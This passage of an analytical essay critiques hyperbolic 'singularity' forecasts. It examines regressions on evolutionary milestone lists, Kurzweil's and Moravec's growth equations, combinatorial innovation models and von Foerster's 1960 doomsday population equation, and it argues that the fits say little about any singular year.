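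The method treats her life and the history of the biosphere in the same way. If the dates on a list lie evenly on a logarithmic scale, counted back from the compiler's present, the slope is −1 and the singular year is that present. Uneven spacing blurs the result without changing it much. One can see why by writing the rate in terms of the time left. If $g$ is the gap, then $y = 1/g$, and

$$\log y = -\log x + \log\frac{x}{g}$$

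This is true of any positive numbers, because the two $\log x$ terms cancel. On the Modis-Kurzweil list, with 2029 as the singular year, $x$ ranges from 79 years to 10 billion years, a factor of more than 100 million, while the ratio $x/g$ stays between 1.3 and 3.0. Korotayev is therefore plotting $-\log x$, plus a small irregular term, against $\log x$, so the slope was almost certain to be close to −1 and $R^2$ close to 1.

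Most of the correlation arises because both axes use the same dates. The ratio $x/g$ can't fall below 1, since no gap can be longer than the time left. It becomes large only if many events fall within a short stretch of logarithmic time, which rarely happens when someone chooses two or three dozen highlights from four billion years.

Korotayev's later application of the method to the early universe illustrates the problem. He used the epochs that physicists distinguish and counted time forwards from the Big Bang. He found that the rate of change falls as $0.549/x^{0.998}$, where $x$ is the time since the Big Bang, with an $R^2$ of 0.999996. He presents this as a law that the growth of complexity in the universe slows down, mirroring the law of accelerating growth on Earth.

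But most of the early boundaries between these epochs lie at round powers of ten, such as $10^{-43}$, $10^{-36}$, $10^{-32}$ and $10^{-12}$ seconds. The inflationary epoch, for example, has an end time 10,000 times its start time. Its length therefore almost equals its end time, and its midpoint is almost exactly half its end time. Korotayev dates the rate to the midpoint, so the rate multiplied by the time is about one half, regardless of what happened during the epoch. His constant of 0.549 is this half, raised a little by the shorter epochs. The $R^2$ is so high because the rates cover 60 powers of ten.

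Some lists would fail the test. A list with one event every hundred million years would have a constant rate and a slope of zero, and Boyer's list has far too many events early in the history of life to fit a single hyperbola. A slope of −1 therefore shows that the dates lie roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. That spacing could come from evolution, from the rule of memory that Schmidhuber suggested, or from the widening intervals Modis used when merging his dates, and the regression cannot distinguish between these causes.

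The fits give singular years of 2027 and 2029, but they should give about 2000 if the lists only reflected their compilers' present. A defender could cite this difference, but for the Modis-Kurzweil list, nearly all of it comes from the last entry, the internet and the human genome. A list evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale would continue from 50 years ago to about 25, 12 and 6, whereas Modis goes straight from 50 to 5. Without the last entry, the regression gives a singular year of about 2005.

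Panov's list gives a less clear result. Without its last event, in 1991, the best-fitting year is about 2025 if the exponent is fixed at 1 and about 2055 if it is free, with an error of around 40 years in both cases. The 18 remaining gaps leave the date too uncertain to confirm or refute the objection.

### What the high R² conceals

On a logarithmic scale, a miss of 30 per cent counts the same whether the gap is fifty years or a billion. The typical miss on the Modis-Kurzweil list is about 20 per cent, which is respectable for such a simple formula but can amount to many years. The curve misplaces the milestone after the first mammals by 31 million years and puts the one after the first stone tools 574,000 years too early. The second error is longer than the period covered by the rest of the list, which starts 555,000 years ago and includes the emergence of our species, farming, writing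 and the internet.

An $R^2$ of 0.9989 also does not establish the singular year, because the same regression fits almost as well with very different years. Fixing $t^*$ at 2000 instead of 2029 gives an $R^2$ of 0.9986, and fixing it at 2100 gives 0.9984.

The fit is better in the middle of this range. The sum of the squared misses is about a fifth higher for 2000 than for 2029, and about two fifths higher for 2100. The usual standard error for the singular year is about 17 years on each of the two lists, so even 2060 would be unsurprising. This calculation assumes that the errors in different gaps are independent, which isn't quite true because each date in the middle of a list ends one gap and starts the next. It also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of events, which is probably larger.

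### How the last gap sets the date

Nearly all the information about the singular year comes from the most recent milestones. Moving that year by 30 years changes the time left at the Cambrian explosion by less than one part in ten million, which is too little to detect in the fossil record, but it changes the time left in 1950 by more than a third. For a given slope and constant, the gaps that start in 1775, 1900 and 1950 supply about 98 per cent of the information about $t^*$ in the Modis-Kurzweil regression. The earlier milestones, including all the biological ones, help only by fixing the slope and the constant.

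Even that limited contribution can shift the forecast by decades. When Korotayev applies Panov's formula to the whole of Panov's list, he gets 2004, as Panov did. When he applies it only to human history, starting from the Middle Palaeolithic, he gets 2064. If one law governed the entire series, the starting point should make little difference. Panov's formula and Korotayev's regression describe the same kind of curve, but their results for the full list differ by 23 years because they give different weight to errors in the last few dates.

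Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists to test a model in which new things arise as combinations of older ones. They plotted the gap itself against the age of the milestone and fitted a straight line, anchored at the last gap on each list. If $\beta$ is the slope of the line, $g_0$ the last gap and $t_0$ the year in which it starts, the singular year is

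$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{g_0}{\beta}$$

They found a slope of 0.513 and a singular year of 2058, plus or minus 18, for the Modis-Kurzweil list, and a slope of 0.608 and a singular year of 2016, plus or minus 3, for Panov's list. The year 2016 had already passed when they wrote. They attribute the differences from Korotayev's dates to the fitting technique, and add that the estimate "strongly depends on the chosen endpoint of the dataset".

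One of these two dates appears to rest on an error. Modis gave the ages of his milestones in years before 2000, but the preprint of the paper that Bellina and colleagues later published in the *European Economic Review* counts them back from 2020. The refit therefore places his 1950 milestone in 1970 and moves the internet and the human genome from 1995 to 2015. Panov's dates are unaffected because he gave his recent events as calendar years, which the preprint converts correctly.

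The error shifts every milestone on the list by the same 20 years, so correcting it leaves the slope unchanged and moves the singular year to 1950 + 45/0.513, or about 2038. This agrees with Korotayev's 2029 within the margin of 18 years. The correction therefore helps his case, and it narrows the gap between the two refitted dates from 42 years to 22.

The 3-year margin for Panov's list is hard to believe. Panov allows 30 per cent leeway in his dates, which has little effect on the shape of the curve but amounts to 15 years for an event 50 years ago. Moving the information revolution from 1950 to 1965 or 1935 would change the singular year to about 2008 or 2027.

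Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity results from treating time as continuous. When they advance their equation one milestone at a time, the next two milestones fall in 2045 and 2065, or in 2025 and 2045 after the correction. The second milestone comes after the singular year, so they conclude that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete version.

In this version, however, each gap equals the previous one divided by 1.513, and gaps that shrink by a fixed ratio add up to a finite total. Starting from 1950, the gaps are 45, 30, 20 and 13 years and so on, which add up to 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would still have to occur before about 2083. Going from milestone to milestone therefore only postpones the singular year by 45 years. The argument does work if one advances the equation by a fixed number of years each time, because the rate then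 stays finite at every step.

Their formula shows how much the endpoint matters. The table applies it to the Modis-Kurzweil list as if the list had ended earlier, keeping the slope at 0.513 and counting ages from 2000.

| Last milestone on the shortened list | Last gap (years) | Singular year |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals (560) | 997 | 1506 |
| Renaissance (1461) | 901 | 2316 |
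| Industrial revolution (1775) | 314 | 2073 |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane (1900) | 125 | 2019 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy (1950) | 50 | 1997 |
| Internet, human genome (1995) | 45 | 2038 |

The predicted years seem to settle down towards the end of the list, as they would on any list of this kind. The formula adds about twice the last gap to the year in which that gap starts, so as the gaps get shorter, the predicted year stays close to the last date on the list. Even so, adding the last entry moves the predicted year by 41 years. Dating the internet to 1990 instead of 1995 would reduce that shift by ten years.

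The shared endpoint also explains most of the agreement between 2027 and 2029 that so impressed Korotayev. With standard errors of about 17 years, two independent estimates would usually differ by more than two years, even if both were measuring something real. But Modis and Panov both put a milestone in 1950 and the next in the early or middle 1990s, so their last gaps are 45 and 41 years. With such similar gaps and constants, the formula was bound to produce similar dates, whatever the lists contained before the twentieth century.

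## What is supposed to make evolution accelerate

The last few dates on a list largely fix its singular year, so a close fit gives little reason to trust that year. Knowing what causes the acceleration would give more reason to trust it. Engineers apply the formula for a falling stone at untested heights because they know gravity still acts there. Several authors have proposed a cause for the milestone curve, and some have written it as an equation.

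### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) first attributes the acceleration to feedback, because evolution uses the best methods from one stage to create the next. In his examples, DNA allowed faster biological experiments, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion let organs such as the brain evolve quickly, and computer-aided design speeds up the design of computers. He adds that as a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, so its growth rate increases.

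The usual objection is that growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that a succession of technologies, each with its own S-curve, keeps growth going. Computing has already moved through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

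Whether a chain of S-curves speeds up depends on how high each one rises and how long it lasts. Suppose each new technology reaches a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If each takes 20 years, the total grows tenfold every 20 years, which is exponential growth. If each takes half as long as the one before, the periods of 20, 10, 5 years and so on add up to 40 years, at which point the total becomes infinite. If each takes twice as long as the one before, growth is slower than exponential. Kurzweil gives a reason to expect a successor technology, but he has to extrapolate its ceiling and arrival date from past data.

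Kurzweil estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts (changes of basic method) doubles about every decade, so the 21st century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That number comes from counting each decade at its final rate, while a continuous count gives about 15,000. Both totals are finite, and neither requires a singularity in any particular year.

The milestones Kurzweil plotted don't show the rate doubling every decade. The gaps after 1900 and 1950 on the Modis-Kurzweil list are 50 and 45 years, so the rate rose by about a tenth in half a century. Doubling every decade would have multiplied it by 32. Kurzweil thinks the acceleration was weaker in the past, but even one doubling in those 50 years would have cut the second gap to 25 years.

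### The equations behind the law

Kurzweil sets out the mathematics in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and $V$ the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that $V$ is proportional to $W$ and that $W$ grows at a rate proportional to $V$. Together these give $dW/dt = kW$, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, so that

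$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k\,e^{ct}\,W \quad\text{and}\quad W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{k}{c}\left(e^{ct}-1\right)\right]$$

This is double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but $W$ is still finite at every date.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers $dW/dt = C^W$, with $C$ greater than 1. If $W$ starts at zero, it does become infinite, at $t = 1/\ln C$, which is a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, rejects this equation because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are finite, and because his computing data match a double exponential.

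The roboticist Hans Moravec had used much the same equation a few years earlier. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge, $W$, multiplies computing speed, $V$, so that $V = e^W$. When people do all the research at a steady pace, $W$ rises steadily and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do the research, $dW/dt = V = e^W$, and both speed and knowledge become infinite in a finite time. The same happens if people and computers both contribute.

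Moravec called his own assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and still got a singularity when computing speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in direct proportion to knowledge.

The boundary lies between these two cases, and it is very fine:

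| Growth of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|
| $dW/dt = W$ | exponential, always finite |
| $dW/dt = W \ln W$ | double exponential, always finite |
| $dW/dt = W (\ln W)^2$ | infinite at a finite date |
| $dW/dt = W^2$ | infinite at a finite date (hyperbola) |
| $dW/dt = e^W$ | infinite at a finite date |

Kurzweil's preferred equation, which he bases on the value of a growing network, is close to the second row. The equations in the second and third rows differ only by a factor of $\ln W$, which is about 14 when $W$ is a million. Only one of the two has a singular year, but no historical record of knowledge is precise enough to tell them apart. A general belief that progress feeds on itself is compatible with every row.

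### Where 2045 comes from

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts has reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil takes a human brain to perform about $10^{16}$ calculations per second, which makes $10^{26}$ for ten billion brains. He expects $1,000 to buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. People would by then be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion lots of $1,000. A year's production would therefore come to $10^{35}$ calculations per second, a billion times the human total. (A single $1,000 machine would only equal the human total. The factor of a billion refers to everything produced in the year.)

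No milestone enters this calculation, so one could delete the milestone graph from the book without moving his date.

The choice of a billion is hard to justify. AI Impacts points out that on Kurzweil's figures, machines produced in the early 2030s would already match all human brains, and it is unclear why this would not count as a profound disruption when the events of the 2040s would. The appendix has a formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys in each year. Combined with spending of a trillion dollars a year, it gives these dates:

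| One year's production, as a multiple of all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 |
| 1 thousand | 2034 |
| 1 million | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 2049 |
| 1 trillion | 2055 |

The billionfold threshold falls in 2049 here, four years after the date Kurzweil gives in the main text. The forecast is fairly robust to errors in the estimates of computing power, since a thousandfold error moves it by only six to eight years. Similarly, if simulating a brain takes $10^{19}$ calculations per second, a higher figure he also gives, a $1,000 machine reaches that level about nine years later. But the date is more than 20 years earlier if the threshold is matching humanity once rather than exceeding it a billionfold, and nothing in the hardware trend favours either threshold.

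Kurzweil says computing capacity is necessary but not sufficient, and he expects the software to come from studying the brain with scanners whose resolution doubles every year. AI Impacts objects that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with the hardware trend, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. The publisher's text for a later Kurzweil book keeps the 2045 date but describes the event as people connecting their brains to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent.

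### Combining old things into new ones

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from existing because its parts already exist. The smartphone was in the adjacent possible in 2000 but not in 1900. Three parts can be used alone (three ways), in pairs (three ways) or all together (one way), which makes seven possibilities. Ten parts give 1,023 possibilities, and twenty give more than a million. If each success becomes a part for later combinations, it increases the number of combinations that are possible next.

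Of all the proposed causes, this one comes closest to explaining the milestone curve, because Bellina and colleagues derive the curve from it. They count every combination of the $M$ elements that exist so far, but they assume that larger combinations are harder to achieve, so a combination of $i$ elements gets a weight of $\alpha^i$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By the binomial theorem, the weights of all the combinations add up to $(1+\alpha)^M - 1$. Dropping the 1, which hardly matters once $M$ is large, and writing $\beta$ for $\ln(1+\alpha)$, they get

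$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \nu\, e^{\beta M}$$

where $\nu$ sets the time scale. This is the equation that Moravec doubted and Kurzweil rejected, with milestones in place of knowledge.

Let $\rho = dM/dt$ be the macrodevelopment rate. To see how it changes, differentiate it:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{dM}{dt}\,\nu e^{\beta M} = \beta\rho^2$$

The rate therefore grows in proportion to its own square. Dividing by $\rho^2$ shows that $1/\rho$, the expected gap between milestones, falls by $\beta$ years every year. It reaches zero at some date $t^*$, and before then

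$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta\,(t^* - t)}$$

This is Korotayev's hyperbola, with $C = 1/\beta$. The number of milestones grows much more slowly than the rate. It rises by the same amount each time the remaining years shrink to a tenth of their previous number, and it becomes infinite only because this can happen infinitely many times.

The derivation is correct, but the equation fits the lists less well than it seems to. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by $1+\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, each gap should be more than half as long as the one before, apart from random variation. On the Modis-Kurzweil list the gaps shrink by an average factor of about 2.1, and on Panov's by about 2.7, so $\alpha$ would have to be 1.1 or 1.7. An $\alpha$ above 1 would give larger combinations more weight than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what Bellina and colleagues assume.

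Bellina and colleagues get values of $\alpha$ below 1 (0.67 and 0.84) by matching each gap between milestones to the rate at the start of the gap, although in their model the rate increases before the gap ends. With $\alpha = 0.67$ and a first gap of six billion years, as on the Modis-Kurzweil list, the gap 25 milestones later should be about 16,000 years. On the list it is 45 years. They warn that the continuous equation is inaccurate when the intervals are long, but their stepwise version does worse, giving a gap of about 190,000 years. The curve is still hyperbolic, because any positive $\beta$ makes it so, but $\alpha$ can't be read as the share of combinations that succeed.

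It is also unclear what the combinations are. An engineer can combine a camera with a telephone, but the elements in this model are milestones, such as the Cambrian explosion and the fall of Rome. Bellina and colleagues write that they know of no specific mechanism behind these events, and so assume that any recombination could matter. Someone could instead count genes or tools, which can be combined, but would then need to show how thousands of them add up to one milestone.

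### When combination does not lead to a singularity

Kauffman and colleagues originally wrote their equation in steps. In its simplest form, with every combination succeeding and nothing ever lost, the next total is

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + 2^{M_t} - 1$$

Starting from one element, this gives 2, then 5, then 36, then about 69 billion. The next number has about 20 billion digits. Every number in the sequence is finite, so this version has no year in which the total becomes infinite. The continuous equation reaches infinity because it lets new elements join further combinations instantly. Real inventions take time to develop and spread, and a model with a fixed minimum delay can't reach infinity at a finite date, although it may reach extremely large values.

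Ageing can prevent runaway growth. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Ricard Solé, Daniel Amor and Sergi Valverde (2016) model inventions that become less useful as parts when they grow old. If old inventions remain available for a very long time, a singularity can still occur under some conditions. If they fade with a characteristic lifetime, there is no singularity, and the number of inventions eventually grows at a steady rate. Some ageing is realistic, since few engineers today build on the valve amplifier or the steam hammer. Genes may age more slowly, since organisms still use some that are billions of years old.

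US patents provide a direct test, because the patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents grew very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. The number of distinct codes rose roughly linearly until 1980. They treat patents as combinations of codes and find that the number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and at that point on the fitted curve, one more code corresponded to about 821 more patents.

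The mechanism is the same as for the milestones, but there is no singularity because a new patent doesn't automatically become a new code. The stock of ingredients grows more slowly than the stock of patents, and however many combinations each new ingredient allows, the total stays finite as long as the number of ingredients does. A singularity requires new combinations to quickly become ingredients themselves. In the only case here where someone has counted both ingredients and combinations, most combinations did not become ingredients this way.

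### Cities that have to innovate ever faster

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that many outputs of a city, such as wages and patents, increase more than proportionally with its population. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises the relation as $Y \propto N^\beta$, where $N$ is the population and $\beta$ is greater than 1. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the combinatorial model. A typical value is about 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 11 per cent more per person. Roads, cables and other infrastructure increase less than proportionally with population.

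If the extra output goes into further growth, then $dN/dt = aN^\beta$, and the time left before the population becomes infinite is

$$t^* - t = \frac{N^{1-\beta}}{a(\beta - 1)}$$

The city formula also has a singular year, but its curve has a different shape from the milestone curve. With $\beta = 1.15$, the population varies as the inverse of the time remaining until that year, raised to the power 6.7. Each doubling of the city's population therefore shortens the remaining time by about 10 per cent, whereas each doubling of the rate on the milestone curve halves it.

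A city cannot grow to infinite size, so something has to interrupt the growth. In the theory, a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new period of growth with a later singular year. Because the city is larger each time, each innovation has to follow the last one sooner. This part of the theory most closely resembles the milestone lists, and it gives a reason for their shrinking gaps. If the gaps between innovations shrink by a fixed ratio, the innovations converge on a date, as the milestones do in Panov's series. Zhang and colleagues conclude that postponing the singularity in this way "does not amount to a final solution" if the intervals keep shrinking.

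The intervals can keep shrinking only while cities keep growing. A city of 10 million that grew tenfold in each period would exceed the world's current population before the end of the third period. The exponent comes mainly from comparing large and small cities at the same date. New York produces more per person than a small town, but ambitious people and profitable firms move to places like New York, so a small town that grew might not follow the same curve.

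The theory does not cover life before cities, which supplies most of the entries on the milestone lists. It also has no universal singular year, because $a$ and $N$ differ between places and periods. Zhang and colleagues think that singularities in AI, urban growth and the environment may occur in the same historical period, since economic growth links them. They call the overlap of AI and the urban economy "plausible—though not established" and insist that the phenomena are different. They also report Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett's hypothesis that a civilisation heading for such a crisis could expand into space or deliberately give up endless growth to last.

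### A law for stars and minerals

Wong and Bartlett, with the mineralogist Robert Hazen and others, have also proposed a single law for evolving systems. *On the Roles of Function and Selection in Evolving Systems* (Wong, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) argues that stars, minerals and living things all evolve in the same general sense. Each consists of many parts that can form many arrangements, and some process keeps certain arrangements and discards others. In life this process is natural selection, while for a mineral it may just be that stable crystals last and unstable ones fall apart. The proposed law is that a system's functional information increases whenever many of its arrangements undergo selection for some function.

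Functional information measures how rare it is to perform a function at least as well as the system does. If $F$ is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do so, then

$$I = -\log_2 F$$

Suppose that about one in a million of the possible RNA strands 100 letters long sticks to a certain molecule strongly enough. Each of those strands has at least 20 bits of functional information. If selection produces a strand that sticks so strongly that only one in a trillion matches it, that strand has 40 bits.

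A common objection is that $F$ depends on which function one has in mind, and that nobody can calculate it for anything as complicated as a cell, because that would require knowing how well every possible arrangement of the cell's atoms would work. Critics can also argue that when the function is simply to persist, the law is close to the truism that lasting things outlast others. Defenders can reply that natural selection also sounds like a truism in a short summary, and that a quantity may be meaningful even if nobody can measure it exactly. Their case would be stronger if the law had predicted something about minerals or stars that chemistry and physics had not.

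Even if the law is true, it doesn't support the milestone forecast, because it gives a direction of change but no equation for the speed. The increase also has a ceiling in a system of fixed size. There are $4^{100}$, or $2^{200}$, possible strands of 100 letters, so no strand can have more than 200 bits, and the gains from selection among them must eventually level off. Further growth requires larger or new kinds of systems, and the law doesn't specify how often those appear.

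### A hyperbola in the sea

The best biological evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is a count of marine animal genera (groups of closely related species) in the fossil record of roughly the last 540 million years. In *Phanerozoic Marine Biodiversity Follows a Hyperbolic Trend*, Alexander Markov and Andrey Korotayev (2007) found that a hyperbola fitted this count much better than an exponential or a logistic curve. They attribute this to a double feedback, in which more kinds of animals make communities more complex, and complex communities allow still more kinds to arise and survive. They compare this to the feedback between population and technology in human history.

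This evidence avoids one weakness of the milestone lists, because nobody had to decide which genera were important. But the number of marine genera cannot be following a curve with the same singular year. If that year were 2029, the time left would have halved more than 20 times since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and the number of genera would have had to double each time, growing more than a millionfold. If the number has doubled since then, the singular year is 66 million years away, and if it has tripled, 33 million. The same kind of curve therefore gives dates that differ by tens of millions of years, depending on what one counts.

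Even the trend is disputed, because fossils are scarcer in older rocks. *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates* (John Alroy and colleagues, 2008) used data on 3.5 million fossil specimens, corrected for uneven sampling, and found only a modest rise in diversity, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, around 100 million years ago. With older counting methods, the same data showed the steep rise. If the correction is right, much of the hyperbolic growth is an artifact of uneven sampling.

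### Does evolution have a direction?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that natural selection drives life towards complexity. Selection favours whatever works in the local environment, and simpler is often better. Many parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors had. Gould still had to explain why the most complex organism alive today is far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago.

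In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould explains the rise in maximum complexity by analogy with a drunkard who staggers along a pavement between a wall and the gutter. He steps at random, but he can't walk through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Life began near the wall, at about the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Lineages that changed at random could hardly become simpler, but some could become more complex. Maximum complexity therefore rose without any drive towards it, while most organisms remained bacteria.

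Gould's argument can explain why a list of record-holders points upwards, but the acceleration would need another explanation. In the simplest version, where every step is the same size, a random walker's typical distance from the wall grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. A large and growing number of lineages would push the record up faster than that, but nothing in the random walk makes the pace rise hyperbolically.

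Richard Dawkins, reviewing Gould's book in 1997, thought Gould had defined progress in a way that made it easy to dismiss. Predators and prey improve against each other for long periods, which gives adaptation a real direction. Dawkins also argued that certain innovations, such as bodies built from repeated segments, made later evolution more productive. This is close to Kurzweil's idea that each stage builds tools for the next, and it is probably the best reason to expect some acceleration in biology. But such innovations are rare and irregular, and an arms race can stall when better weapons use more resources than they bring in. Dawkins's argument therefore supports occasional bursts of faster evolution, but not a rate that grows in proportion to its own square for four billion years.

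### Whether one cause can cover everything

Kurzweil's law is supposed to hold from the Big Bang onwards. *Making AI Inevitable* traces how he began with computer hardware and came to describe the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. Critics have accused him of making a religious argument. Henry Adams made a similar leap in 1904, when he based a general law of acceleration on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought.

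Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how many offspring each variant leaves. Galaxies vary, but they don't produce young galaxies that inherit their successful features. Stars come somewhat closer to meeting these conditions, since new stars form partly from the material of dead ones, but burning longer doesn't cause a star to leave behind more long-burning stars. Gravity and nuclear reactions can build up structure over cosmic history, but this process is different from natural selection.

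The break between biology and technology is smaller but still large. Genes pass mostly from parent to offspring, with bacteria as the main exception, while an engineer can borrow from any field and plan several steps ahead. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician who popularised the idea of the singularity, listed competition among the forces behind it, because people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first. That competition may well speed up AI research, but it can't have sped up the evolution of the first cells with nuclei. If causes of different strengths took over at different stages, it would be surprising for one constant to hold throughout. The latest cause would also matter far more for the 21st century than the average over four billion years.

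Defenders reply that the single curve is itself the evidence for a single cause. Bellina and colleagues favour a common framework but reject a version of this reasoning, writing that earlier authors wrongly treated the hyperbolas for population and for milestones as products of the same process. In their models, population grows hyperbolically because of interactions between pairs. For milestones, the rate at which they occur grows hyperbolically, and combinations of every size contribute.

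The shape of an accelerating curve is weak evidence about its cause, as a bouncing rubber ball shows. If a ball dropped on a hard floor loses half its speed at each bounce, each interval between bounces is half as long as the one before. The bounce rate at the time $t$ of any bounce is then exactly $2/(t^* - t)$, where $t^*$ is the time at which the ball comes to rest. This is almost the same formula as the one Korotayev fitted to the Modis-Kurzweil list. But the ball has no feedback, inheritance or recombination, and its bounces become more frequent because it is losing energy.

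## World population and economic output

Korotayev also cites world population growth as evidence for a common law behind the milestones. World population grew for many centuries along the same type of curve, $C/(t^* - t)$. The population curve's singular year, 2027, matches the one from Panov's list and is within two years of the one from the Modis-Kurzweil list. He writes that this similarity between the formulas strengthened his belief in the milestone curve.

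Predictions based on population are also easier to test than those based on milestones. Counting people doesn't require judging which events are important enough to include, and the predicted date, 13 November 2026, has already passed.

### The doomsday equation

The date comes from *Doomsday*, a short paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, with Mora and Amiot (1960). *Doomsday* starts from the usual equation for a growing population, $dN/dt = aN$, where $N$ is the number of individuals and $a$ is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually let $a$ fall as $N$ rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This gives the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles quite well.

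Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A large enough coalition of people stops competing internally and acts like a single player in a game against nature, so more people could mean better living conditions. They therefore let $a$ rise with $N$, as $a = a_0 N^{1/k}$, which leads to

$$N = \frac{K}{(t^* - t)^k}$$

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the three constants by least squares. They got $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$, $k = 0.990$ and $t^* = 2026.87$, plus or minus 5.5 years. The fit was typically off by about 7 per cent. A date of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November. They chose Friday the 13th, obviously as a joke given the margin of error, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) notes that the day would have been von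 Foerster's 115th birthday.

It is harder to tell how much of the rest was a joke. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* reports that von Foerster had trained as a magician and that he never indicated the paper was a joke when he defended it against critical letters. The paper contains a serious argument for lowering the birth rate, but it also runs the formula backwards and puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

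Any positive $k$ in this equation makes a growing population infinite at some finite date, so the 24 estimates could determine only that date. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, argues in an essay summarised by Asharq Al-Awsat that the way a modeller builds a model limits the results it can produce. That criticism applies both to this equation and to fitting $C/(t^* - t)$ to a list of milestones.

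### The forecast against the facts

Korotayev rounds the exponent to 1 and the year to 2027, and writes world population as $215{,}000/(2027 - t)$ million. He reports an $R^2$ of 0.996 for the years 1000 to 1970. The table compares both versions with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Original formula | Rounded formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
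| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.8 |

Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. Korotayev dates the break to the early 1970s, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the predictions held until about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

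They mostly describe the same events with different formulas. The original formula's figure for 1960 was already slightly too low, and population then grew by about 2 per cent a year, faster than the formula predicted. Growth began to slow around 1970, but population stayed above the forecast until the mid-1990s. The break appears much earlier in the growth rate than in the total. By 1990 the formula predicted growth of 2.7 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8 per cent and falling. Anyone checking only the total would have thought the forecast was accurate some twenty years after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

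According to UN figures cited in *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), the world now has about 8.3 billion people, and the population should stop growing in the 2080s at around 10.3 billion. According to Woolhouse, the number of children under 15 peaked in 2021.

Pielke defends the paper in one respect. It said that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and in that sense it showed that the trend could not last another century. He is more critical of its use as a forecast. Nobody in 1960 could say whether a typical miss of 7 per cent was good or bad, because there was no record of earlier forecasts of this kind to compare it with. There is no such record for the milestone forecasts either.

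Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly below half that level. The population is still growing because people live longer and because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains how a larger population would raise its own growth rate, which the coalition argument leaves mostly unexplained. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it. Technology therefore improves twice as fast with twice as many people. Better technology produces more food, which for most of history led to a larger population.

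Let $A$ be the level of technology. Kremer's two assumptions are roughly

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gN \quad\text{and}\quad N = cA^m$$

where $g$, $c$ and $m$ are constants. The second equation makes population grow $m$ times as fast as technology in percentage terms, so

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = mg\,N^2$$

This is the equation of a hyperbola. It requires only that more children survive because their society has more knowledge, not that people have more children when they have more neighbours.

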